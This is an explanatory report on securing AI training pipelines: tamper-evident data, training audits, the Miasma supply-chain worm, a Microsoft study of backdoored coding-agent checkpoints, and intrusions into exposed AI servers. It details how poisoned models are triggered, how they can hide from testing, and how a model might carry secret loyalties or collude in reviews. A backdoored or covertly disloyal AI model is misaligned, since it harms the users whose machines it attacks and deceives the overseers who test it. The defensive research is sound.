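These measures slow research. Banerjee and Aarne call the slowdown a "productivity tax" and see it as a reason companies have not adopted many of them. Research suffers more than most software work because researchers try many small changes and discard most of them. Someone who tries ten changes a day, one after another, and waits half an hour for each approval spends five hours waiting. Dividing knowledge among teams can also make the work worse, and Banerjee and Aarne accept that it might lead to poorer data filters. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that proposals that ignore these drawbacks tend to produce inertia, and urges companies to ask their staff how tighter security would change their work.

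Developers could require strict approval only for their largest training runs and most important datasets, but that would probably have exempted the work disrupted in the ByteDance case, since the company says the interference affected only a research project. Limiting who may stop a job and making shared files read-only take almost none of researchers' time, so a company can apply both measures everywhere. Together they would have blocked the admitted acts and the alleged change to the encoder.

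Another reply to the objection is that AI agents are taking over the engineering, so they would face much of the friction. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent can request a new credential for every task, fill in the change request and work on something else while it waits. A company can also confine agents to isolated environments that human researchers would find intolerable.

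This reply works better for the paperwork than for the approvals. If agents write more changes, people have more to review. AI reviewers could shorten the queue, but two copies of one model wouldn't give independent approvals. If the model has a backdoor or goals of its own, one copy might approve code in which the other has hidden something. *Closing the AI Security Gap* raises a similar worry about collusion when companies use AI to assess the risks of their internal models.

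Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees could use models from different developers to check each other's work. An AI company could do the same with its training code, but it might have to show that code to a competitor's model. Having a person approve changes to the data and code of a major training run therefore still seems worth the delay.

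## A 2026 proposal for tamper-evident training data and model weights

Permissions and reviews offer little protection against an insider whose job includes editing the training data, but developers can store the data and the model so that any later change leaves evidence. Banerjee and Aarne propose a way to do this in *AI Integrity*, which they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Banerjee also covered the infrastructure side in a May 2026 article for The Substrate, the newsletter of the institute's compute policy team.

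Both texts open with a fictional attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of several engineers at an AI company, study its data filters, and fill public code repositories with poisoned code that the filters will miss. The company trains a coding model on this data, and the model then adds exploitable bugs whenever it recognises American software. In the IAPS study, the company discovers the backdoor only after about nine months, and by then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code.

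The scheme covers the training data, the model's weights and the filters. It is a list of measures rather than a working system, and Banerjee and Aarne say several of them need more research.

### Sealing a finished dataset

When a dataset is ready for training, the developer copies it to write-once storage, meaning drives or storage services where files can be added but not overwritten or deleted. An intruder with an engineer's password could still read the data but not edit it. To correct a mistake, the team would need a second person's approval to store a new version beside the old one.

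Write-once storage is awkward when a developer has to delete something, for example because a user has withdrawn permission to train on a chat. The system then needs an exception, and anyone who can use it can also tamper with the data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore add periodic hashing, which would reveal a change even if someone got around the storage rules. Hashing text takes little compute. At about four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens come to roughly 40 terabytes, which one server reading a gigabyte per second could hash in about 11 hours.

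A single hash of the whole dataset would show that something had changed but not which file. Checking one file would also mean reading all the others. A hash tree avoids both problems. Suppose the dataset has 1,048,576 files, which is 2 to the power of 20:

1. The developer hashes every file, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes.
2. Pairing and hashing again leaves 262,144. After 20 rounds only one hash remains, called the root, and it depends on every file.
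3. To prove that one file is unchanged, the storage operator supplies the file and the 20 hashes that were its partners on the way up, one from each round.
4. The checker hashes the file, joins the result with the first partner, hashes again, and continues through all 20. If the final result equals the root, the file is the one the developer sealed.

With 32-byte hashes, the whole proof is 640 bytes, and doubling the number of files adds only one hash to it. If a full check produces the wrong root, the developer can find an altered file quickly by comparing the new tree with a saved copy of the old one and following the mismatched hashes down from the root.

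The root needs protection because an attacker who can replace it can build a new tree over poisoned files. The developer can sign the root and leave a copy with someone outside the company. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed putting the starting weights and a description of the training method into the same signed tree as the data, so that a verifier could later check how the developer trained the network.

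Periodic checks can also miss a temporary change. Training jobs often read from a temporary copy on faster disks, which are not write-once. An insider could swap a file there just before the job reads it and put the original back afterwards. To detect this, the job itself would have to check each file against the sealed tree when loading it.

Because hashes cannot undo the changes they reveal, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep several tamper-proof copies in different places and hash each one regularly. This protects against fires and failed drives as well as attackers. It would protect much less against an administrator with full control of every site, so different people should control different copies.

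### Recording where the data came from

Banerjee and Aarne want a log of every change to the data, which would also help investigators work out which processing step let poison in or created it. A useful entry would contain the root hash of the input, the exact version and settings of the program, and the root hash of the output. An investigator could run the same program on the same input and compare the results. If an engineer had secretly used a different filter, the outputs would not match. This works only if the developer has kept the input, which is a reason to seal the raw crawl as well as the finished dataset. Keeping the raw crawl would also let the developer run a better filter over it later.

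Besides the address and collection time of each web page, the source records should name the model that generated each synthetic sample. This matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output acquires one of that model's traits even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. The effect occurs only if both models come from the same base model, so Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to be especially careful with data generated by the model they are currently training.

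An attacker might exploit something similar on purpose. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from a research organisation, suggests that an attacker could copy the weights midway through training and fine-tune the copy to have a secret loyalty. The attacker would then calculate the difference between the two sets of weights and search for innocent-looking data that pushes the original model in the same direction. Forethought offers this as an idea for researchers to test, so it may not work. If it does, a content filter would have little to detect, and the best warning might be a record showing that someone created the data midway through the training run.

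Records about purchased data depend on the vendor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest auditable chain-of-custody records, which would show who had handled the data, but they say vendors still need better ways to assure buyers that the data is sound. Hashing also doesn't verify that a record is true. If a contractor enters a false source before the developer seals the dataset, the tree will preserve the false entry.

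### Why weights are harder to check during training

The hash check on served weights works because finished weights stay fixed. Banerjee and Aarne want the hardware to enforce the check, since an intruder who controls the server might report the correct hash while running a different model. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software on the machine, is meant to deal with this. They also want a log of who approved each release, what tests the developer ran, and how the model should behave.

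Verifying which weights a model uses is harder for a customer without access to the server. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which the operator commits to a model's weights once and later proves that a particular output came from them. In a test on Llama 2 70B, the one-time registration took about 5.4 hours. Recomputing one output in a form suitable for proof took another 13.5 hours, and generating the proof took 21 minutes. The verifier could then check the proof in 46 seconds without a copy of the weights. The researchers divided the computation into 163 pieces, and the proof covered 5 of them. That should be enough to catch a swap of the whole model, which would falsify nearly every piece, but if only one piece were false, a single audit would have about a 3% chance of finding it. At these speeds, the method is suitable for occasional spot checks.

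During training, there is no approved hash to compare against. Each step computes a new state from the current state of the training run and a batch of data, S(i) = T(S(i−1), x(i)), so nobody can know the correct hash of S(i) without carrying out the step. A hash of a saved checkpoint therefore shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer saved it, but not that the declared data and code produced it.

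To close this gap, Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the details of every training step, which might include the weights before and after, the gradients, the random seeds and the data batch. They expect this to need too much storage, and a rough calculation supports them. At full precision, each parameter takes up about 12 bytes, counting its weight and the two running averages that a common optimiser keeps for it. For the hypothetical model of 5 trillion parameters in their filter calculation, one snapshot would be 60 terabytes, more than all the text in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 6 million terabytes.

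A developer could instead save a hash of every step and a full checkpoint only occasionally. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which Banerjee and Aarne cite on this point, describes a similar arrangement for outside inspectors. The developer keeps the data batches and periodic snapshots of the weights, and the inspector initially receives only their hashes. To check a stretch of training, the auditor restores the checkpoint before it, repeats the steps and compares the hashes. This works only if repeating a step gives exactly the same result.

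### Repeating a training run

Repeating an ordinary training run does not give exactly the same result. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they finish can vary. This order affects the total because computers round after each addition. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

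*DASH* (2026) measured the effect by computing the same gradients ten times. The largest deviation averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049 with ordinary software, depending on the set-up, and zero with software that fixes the order. These deviations are small, but they can build up over many steps, and even the slightest difference gives a completely different hash.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is designed for a client who pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model, though a developer could use the same method to check its own staff. The company records a hash of each training step and regularly saves the full state of the run, including the optimiser's averages, the random-number generator and the position in the data. The auditor chooses random steps to repeat only after the company has sealed these records, so the company cannot prepare for the check. The repeated steps must match the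 records bit for bit, because an attacker could hide small changes within any tolerance and let them add up.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted two false reports and one skipped update. A random audit of ten steps found one of the false reports, and separate targeted checks found the other two violations. The random audit took 145 seconds, even though it stopped at the eighth step on its list, while the training took 363 seconds. Checking a step is slow because the auditor must also repeat the steps since the last checkpoint.

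Sampling works badly against an attacker who changes very little. If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s of the N steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is 1 − C(N−k, s)/C(N, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and ten checks, this is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. The extra steps that the auditor repeats along the way improve these odds somewhat. Xia and colleagues tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual error or update sizes. For a given chance of picking a false step, this reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. It increased the time by 38% when the violations were skipped updates, which did not stand out.

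An auditor could have better odds of catching someone who adds a backdoor to a long training run, because this may take poison in many separate updates, as the researchers behind the 250-document experiment suspected. Suppose an insider slips unrecorded poison into 100 steps of a long run. An auditor who repeats a random 1% of the steps would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing all the poisoned ones. Repeating 3% would reduce this to about 5%. The insider could lower the risk of being caught by concentrating the poison in fewer steps, but would then probably need more of it overall.

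Another method takes less compute because it doesn't require repeating the training run exactly. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. A checker can therefore compare the model's error on the claimed data with its error on other text to see whether the model improved on the claimed data at the right checkpoint. The developer has to fix the order of the data and record the random seeds, but otherwise trains as usual. However, the researchers point out that any check that uses much less compute than the original training is almost certain to miss a change to only a few data points, which may be enough for a simple backdoor.

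In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made every step of a training run repeatable on different kinds of hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can audit one step by repeating it on a home computer, and many volunteers could together audit the whole run. The audit depends on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library for repeatable arithmetic.

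Gensyn estimates that training this way takes about five times as long as optimised training, but that figure leaves out hashing, which added about six seconds to every step. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for optimised software on the same machines. Training therefore took about 6.7 times as long, and a run that took four weeks could have taken about four days. Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of the hashing delay by hashing on the GPUs.

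Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, reached the same goal across chips from two makers with much less overhead. They used four-bit numbers, whose products are so short that the hardware can usually add them without rounding. When there is no rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their software checks whether this holds for each result and recomputes the exceptions exactly. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

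| Method | What the checker can establish | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Most of the claimed data went into the model | As little as 1.3% of training compute |
| Xia and colleagues | Sampled steps match the record, on the same type of hardware | 13–50% longer training at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit |
| Rhyner and colleagues | A repeated run gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips | 12–61% longer steps with large inputs |
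| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step matches the record, on many types of hardware | About 6.7 times the training time, including hashing |

In the tests by Xia and colleagues, hashing and saving the records added less than 1% to the training time, and nearly all the remaining slowdown came from making the arithmetic repeatable. A developer that checks its own runs on its own machines can avoid much of this slowdown. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of only 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core software, which repeats a run exactly, provided the set-up stays the same. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek has already made the training of its V4 model repeatable from end to end, so repeatable training is practical for large models. Outside inspectors with different hardware would need one of the slower methods.

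### Protecting the filters

Someone who cannot alter a sealed dataset may try to weaken the filter that decides what goes into it. Banerjee and Aarne explain that an attacker can replace the filter with a less accurate one or interfere with its development, for example by poisoning its training examples. The filter's program and training data therefore need hashes, approvals and logs, just as the model's data does.

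The filter also has to stay secret, because the attackers in the 2028 story only needed to study it. A company can make the filter harder to study by storing it away from the systems most engineers use and recording who opens it.

A test with planted poison is more informative when it uses more samples. Suppose the developer plants 300 samples and the filter catches them all. If the filter missed 1% of such samples, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A miss rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, if the planted samples resemble the real poison and the filter's mistakes are independent.

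That is enough to detect serious damage, since a filter that had begun to miss 5% of poison would almost certainly fail. But 300 samples cannot distinguish a filter that catches 99% of poison from one that catches 99.9%, and an attacker needs only a tenth as much poison to get the same amount past the weaker filter. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 samples.

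The condition that the samples resemble real poison is harder to meet. An insider could edit the filter to pass any document containing a secret word. The filter would still catch all 300 planted samples, since none contains the word, and only a review of the program or a check of its hash would reveal the change. For some attacks, there is also no obvious sample to plant. Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors, which a model learns by generalising, so neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data. They know of no technique that detects such data.

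Planted samples also pose a small risk, because any that the filter misses will enter the training set unless they are removed. The developer has to keep a list of the planted samples and remove any that remain before sealing the data. If an insider can read this list, the test loses much of its value.

### Where companies stood in January 2026

Forethought distinguishes three situations a company might be in. In all three, the company tests the finished model for hidden goals. In the best one, Plan A, it also prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Under Plan B it protects the deployed model but does not track the data, and under Plan C it does neither.

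On 7 January 2026, Forethought guessed that the leading AI companies were in Plan C. It gave no evidence and described the piece as a rough research note. If the guess was right, an attacker with access to the servers had little reason to poison any data, because it would have been easier to replace the deployed model with one trained to be disloyal. Companies in that position should protect the deployed weights first. Hashing a finished model takes little work, whereas tracking every piece of training data means rebuilding much of the pipeline.

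Forethought does not expect Plan B to be enough in the long run, because an attacker could still insert data that nobody had recorded. It thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI systems will by then be able to do much of the engineering. But it notes that if defenders need a complete record of the data, companies may have to start building the systems for it well in advance.

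### Poison that was there before the seal

Even under Plan A, most of the scheme would not have helped stop the 2028 attack. The officers poisoned the data before the company sealed it, so every hash would have matched and every training step would have repeated exactly.

When Xia and colleagues simulated this case, their audit caught poison in the sealed dataset 0% of the time, however many steps it checked. This follows from the design, because a company that trains correctly on the agreed data has broken no rule. Poisoned data from outside the sealed dataset counted as a violation, and the chance of catching it rose with the number of affected steps. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say their audit can expose the use of undisclosed data but does not remove biases from a model.

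In the story, the scheme would have been most useful while the officers were preparing their poison and after it was discovered. Better protection of the filters might have stopped the officers from tailoring their poison to them, or at least left a record of stolen accounts reading the filter code. The log of releases would have shown when the company had served the poisoned model, so customers could have limited their search to code written in that period. The source records would have linked one poisoned file to others from the same repository, and the saved checkpoints might have given the company an earlier version to return to.

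However, the company has to find at least one poisoned file before it can use the source records. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem, even for defenders who already know what the backdoor does. They think it is easier than filtering for every possible kind of poison, because investigators can search for one known behaviour, such as writing insecure code. But with an inductive backdoor, the data might contain no examples of that behaviour.

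## The Miasma worm: stolen credentials and validly signed malware

Much of the software that prepares training data and runs training jobs comes from outside the company. Developers download open-source packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and each package runs with the permissions of whoever installs it. A malicious package on a machine that cleans training data could change the data before the company seals it.

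In May and June 2026, attackers took over packages and code repositories belonging to Microsoft and Red Hat and spread a worm called Miasma, which copied itself from one victim to the next and stole passwords and keys. Many of the infected packages had valid signatures.

### From one stolen token to 73 repositories

Miasma is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that a group called TeamPCP released publicly in mid-May, according to The Hacker News (2026). NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* attributes the June attacks to TeamPCP, but anyone could have used the code by then.

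The first attack on Microsoft also came in May, when someone uploaded three malicious versions of its durabletask package, which runs long workflows, to PyPI. The security firm StepSecurity found that the attacker had bypassed Microsoft's build process and used a stolen publishing token, a key that lets its holder release new versions.

Red Hat was the next victim. The company's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension gave the attackers control of a GitHub account, which they used on 29 May to add code to Red Hat's repositories. Infected versions of 32 packages appeared on npm on 1 June, in two bursts of less than three minutes each, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*.

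The malware ran as soon as someone installed an infected package. It searched for credentials for GitHub, npm and the three largest cloud providers, according to an analysis Microsoft (2026) published on 2 June. On build machines, it read secrets directly from memory, which bypassed the software that hides them in logs. It then used stolen publishing rights to release infected versions of the victim's other packages. It also planted a decoy token that could trigger the deletion of the victim's files if someone revoked it. The security company Securonix (2026) reported that the worm had reached 57 more packages from other maintainers by 3 June.

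Red Hat says none of its products contained the infected packages. The packages were parts of a web console, and the company released no new version of the console while they were available. Its release process also removes scripts that run at installation.

Removing those scripts would not have helped against the next attack. On 5 June, someone used the contributor account from the May attack to add configuration files to durabletask's GitHub repository. These files ran the malware when a developer opened the repository's folder in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, or in some ordinary editors, even if the developer installed nothing.

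GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds, which broke the build systems of projects that relied on them, Jones (2026) reported in *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections*. The 105 seconds covers only the takedown, which StepSecurity says began hours after the malicious change, contrary to a claim relayed in The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub contained the attack in that time.

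Microsoft told BleepingComputer (*GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*) that it had temporarily removed the repositories while it investigated, had since restored them all, and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the content. Outside researchers suspect that Microsoft never fully replaced the credentials stolen in May. The reuse of the same account supports this but does not prove it.

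### Whether the attacks poisoned any models

No poisoned model or dataset is known to have resulted from these attacks, and neither Microsoft's analysis nor Red Hat's bulletin mentions one. One of the disabled repositories was called llm-fine-tuning, but GitHub disabled repositories as a precaution, so the worm may not have changed it.

It is also unclear whether attackers reached PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles the routine parts of training a model. Clauday's *Miasma* (2026) mentions in passing that a related worm hit the library in May, but this is a weak source. The infected packages that Microsoft and Red Hat identified were JavaScript libraries for a web console.

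The stolen keys could still have been useful for poisoning. An AI developer's cloud key may open the storage that holds the training data. A key with write access would let a thief alter any dataset not yet moved to write-once storage, and a key with only read access would let them study the filters. Miasma collected cloud keys from everyone it infected, so its operators did not have to target AI companies to get this access.

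### What a signed build record proves

Red Hat's packages went out through a system designed to avoid stolen publishing tokens. Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* notes that the publisher did not need a long-lived token at all. The system works roughly as follows:

1. A change to the code starts a build job on GitHub's servers, and GitHub gives the job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the job.
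2. npm accepts the finished package because its owner has registered that job as a trusted publisher.
3. A signing service called Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for the same identity, and the job uses it to sign a build record. The record contains the package's hash, the repository and the exact version of the code that went into it, and the build system that made it.

Anyone who downloads the package can check that its hash matches the record and that the signature is valid. These checks prove that the file came from that build system and repository and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the person using a GitHub account was its owner or that the code is safe.

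The attackers published the first infected packages with valid credentials and signatures. They controlled an account that could start the build job, so GitHub issued a fresh token and the job signed an accurate record of what it had built. Short-lived credentials did not stop the attackers, because they could get a new one when they needed it. The signature may have helped them, since some scanners treat signed packages as trustworthy, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

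Microsoft says the records were forged in the later stage, when the worm republished its victims' packages. But the worm obtained them through Sigstore, so presumably the signatures were valid and the records were misleading about how the packages were built.

A stricter check could have caught the Red Hat packages. The security firm Wiz found that the attackers had bypassed code review by using orphan commits, which are changes with no link to the project's earlier history. Red Hat could have allowed publication only from a branch where a second person approves every change. A downloader could also have checked the commit in the build record against the project's reviewed history.

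Build records would have been more useful against the May attack on durabletask. The attacker uploaded the malicious files directly, so Microsoft's build system never produced them. Anyone who required a build record from that system could have rejected them.

### Signed models and malicious model files

Developers can sign models in the same way, by signing a hash of the weights. This protects users from altered copies. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent model a hidden behaviour. The edited copy would not match the original developer's signature, however small the change.

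However, the signature has to cover more than the weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the final output on fifteen systems without touching the weights. They changed a configuration file and the wrapper, which is the script that builds the prompt and formats the answer. Their attack needs a secret key on the machine where the model runs, so uploading the files isn't enough, but a simpler malicious wrapper could work without one. A publisher can partly protect against such changes by signing the whole bundle.

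Models from sharing sites such as Hugging Face can also contain ordinary malware. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, so a malicious model can run any program the attacker chooses. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only the weights and some descriptive text. Models in these formats can still contain backdoors, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

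### A gate for outside models and datasets

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes combining these checks in an admission gate that every outside model, dataset or package would have to pass before entering a system used for training or serving users.

The supplier provides signed claims about how it made the file and how others can use it safely. For a model, these include the hashes of the training data, the version of the training code, the software environment, the file format, any embedded code and the results of earlier scans. The claims are tied to the file's hash, so nobody can attach a good model's paperwork to a bad one. The gate then does the following:

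- It checks the format and refuses unsafe ways of loading the file.
- It verifies any signatures and build records.
- It scans the packages and files for malicious code without running them.
- If the company has suitable monitoring tools, it can load the file in an isolated environment and watch for unexpected programs or network connections.

The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the file, and records the reasons. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model with no signature, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can ask the supplier for a signature or convert the file to a safe format. If a test load shows suspicious network traffic, the gate blocks the file.

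Tan and colleagues have produced a threat model, a list of claims and a design, but have not yet reported any measurements. They plan to test the gate on a malicious package in a private registry, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They also want to measure how long the checks take and how many harmless files the gate blocks.

That last number could determine whether anyone uses it. Few outside suppliers sign detailed claims today, so a strict gate might quarantine most of what researchers want to download, and staff would soon get used to granting exceptions. A strict gate could also inflate the measure of coverage. Tan and colleagues plan to count the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, but many harmless models would also trigger a rule against missing signatures.

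The gate might have caught Red Hat's infected packages, but only if it scanned them despite their valid signatures. The malware was a 4.29-megabyte block of scrambled code set to run at installation, which a scanner could have detected. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks are not enough to detect backdoors in a model's weights.

### Microsoft's study of backdoored coding agents

Microsoft researchers examined this remaining threat in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, a post on the company's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University give detailed results for checkpoints.

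The attacker in the paper fine-tunes an open model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as a useful coding model. The researchers did this with the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, both small enough to run on a user's own machine. They trained each model on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned examples, in which the agent reads a trigger in a file or a command's output and then issues a harmful command. Depending on the version of the backdoor, the command deleted the user's files, leaked the user's later commands or let the attacker connect to the machine. To restore the coding ability lost in this stage, the researchers then gave each model a short round of reinforcement learning, in which it practised tasks and was rewarded for solving them.

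On tasks like those in training, the backdoor worked in 86–100% of trials at the two main doses. The researchers also put the trigger in five public code repositories that the models had not trained on. Here the dose mattered much more:

| Poisoned examples, relative to clean tasks | Approximate number | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Up to 240 | 0% |
| 25% | 600 | 33–63% |
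| 50% | 1,200 | 84–95% |

These doses are high because the attacker controls the whole training set. The results therefore apply more to poisoned checkpoints than to poisoned datasets. Someone who added a few dozen examples to another developer's data would probably have failed with this method. The doses are also not directly comparable to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a much simpler behaviour during pre-training.

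Ordinary use would seldom have exposed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the models never issued the harmful command in the main test conditions, except in one where they issued it in 5% of trials on average. The reinforcement learning hardly changed the backdoor, but it raised the smaller model's score on one coding benchmark to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%, so a user comparing scores might have preferred the poisoned version.

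Syros and colleagues say that this training recovers most or all of the lost ability, but the larger model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified came close to the original only when they left out runs that had exceeded the time limit. With those runs included, its score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% when they added the backdoor and was still 47.3% after the final round.

The attack's success also depended on the program running the model. The researchers prepared the poison for Claude Code, where the two models' attacks succeeded in 97% and 91% of trials. Without any changes, the rates were 74% and 77% in the program Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers could also limit the backdoor to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. When that tool was missing, or when the model ran in Pi, the trigger never set off the attack, so a company that tested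 the model in a different program could easily have missed the backdoor. The only faint sign of it in these two settings was that the larger model issued the harmful command in 1–2% of trials without the trigger.

The backdoored models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before acting. When the researchers removed this reasoning from the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. A monitor that reads the reasoning might therefore catch this version of the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

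They recommend checking where a model came from, testing its behaviour in the program where it will run, confining the agent to an isolated environment and giving it as few permissions as possible. They did not measure how well these defences work. Isolation and limited permissions seem the most dependable, because they do not require finding the backdoor first. An agent without network access cannot send the user's commands to an attacker, even if its model is backdoored.

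### What signatures, scans and pinned versions stop

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package, preferably identified by its hash, instead of the latest one. Microsoft recommended it after the Red Hat attack. The three controls cover different threats:

| Threat | Signature or build record | File scan | Pinned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file after release | Stops it | May find added malware | Stops it if the pin includes a hash |
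| A thief uploads a package directly, as with durabletask | Stops it if users require a build record | May find the malware | Protects users who stay on an earlier version |
| A thief uses the normal build system, as at Red Hat | Does not stop it | May find the malware | Protects users who stay on an earlier version |
| A model file runs code when loaded | Does not stop it if the attacker signed the file | Often finds it, and a safe format prevents it | Does not help if the pinned file is malicious |
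| The publisher put a backdoor in the weights | Does not stop it | Misses it | Does not help if the pinned model has the backdoor |

Scans also miss malware that arrives later. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration in which a repository's files contained nothing obviously harmful for a scanner to find, but its setup step fetched a command from elsewhere that gave the attacker control of the developer's account.

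Pinned versions miss later security fixes, so developers eventually have to update them. A compromise is to wait before accepting each new version. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Heaton (2026), in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, points out that a short delay would have helped, but a list of approved extensions would not have, because this was the official extension. A day's delay would probably have avoided the Red Hat packages too, since the attack became public on the day they appeared.

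Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Security firms examine new packages quickly, but according to Syros and colleagues, no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. A poisoned model could therefore sit on a sharing site for months without anyone detecting it.

The software also has to enforce the pin. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that the agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

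## Attacks on exposed AI servers: intrusion detection and monitoring

Some of the servers that pass requests to models, run data workflows or schedule training jobs accept commands from the open internet, because their software has a flaw or nobody set up a login. Attackers can use them to get into an AI company's systems without a stolen key or an infected package. Criminals have broken into many of these servers since 2023, mostly to steal keys and mine cryptocurrency. Some of the servers could also reach training data and weights.

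### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe break-ins at three kinds of AI server. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that receives requests from a company's applications and forwards them to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It holds the company's keys for those providers. The attackers probably combined two flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands on the server and another that let them skip the login. They then did the following:

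1. They read the gateway's settings, picked out anything that looked like a key or password, and sent it to their own server. Their script had three ways of sending data, in case one was missing or blocked.
2. They downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary system service.
3. They installed software for mining cryptocurrency and removed other criminals' miners.
4. They used a stolen database password to copy the gateway's records, including the keys it had issued to the company's own users.
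5. They added their own login key to a service account and locked some of their files to make them harder to delete.

RAGFlow, the software in the next case, helps a model answer questions from a company's documents. Microsoft could not tell which flaw the attackers used. Several days before the break-in, someone had made the server fetch an outside web address, apparently as a test. The attackers later added a hidden file that RAGFlow loaded every time it started. Whenever an administrator entered a new provider key, code in the file sent the attackers a copy. The code suppressed its own errors, so RAGFlow kept working even if the copying failed. Microsoft found no cryptocurrency miner in this case.

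Kestra runs workflows, or series of automated tasks. The attackers probably bypassed its login and submitted a workflow containing their own commands, which Kestra ran. They read the passwords and keys of other programs on the same machine and installed a miner. Later they saved stolen data in Kestra's storage, which left fewer suspicious files.

According to Microsoft (2026), the most useful early sign in the LiteLLM case was that the gateway had started command shells and Python scripts. A program that only forwards requests does not need to do this. Other traces included the changed start-up file in RAGFlow and connections to a mining pool, a service through which miners share work and income.

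Microsoft does not report that anyone altered training data or weights, but similar access could have allowed it. If a company prepared its training data in Kestra, these attackers could have rewritten that data. LiteLLM's records also include the address of each model, so an intruder who could edit those records might redirect requests to a poisoned model elsewhere. Users would then get the poisoned model's answers even though the company's own weights were unchanged.

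Patching LiteLLM is necessary but carries its own risk, because attackers also got malicious code into one of its releases, as Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (2026).

### Attacks on Ray clusters

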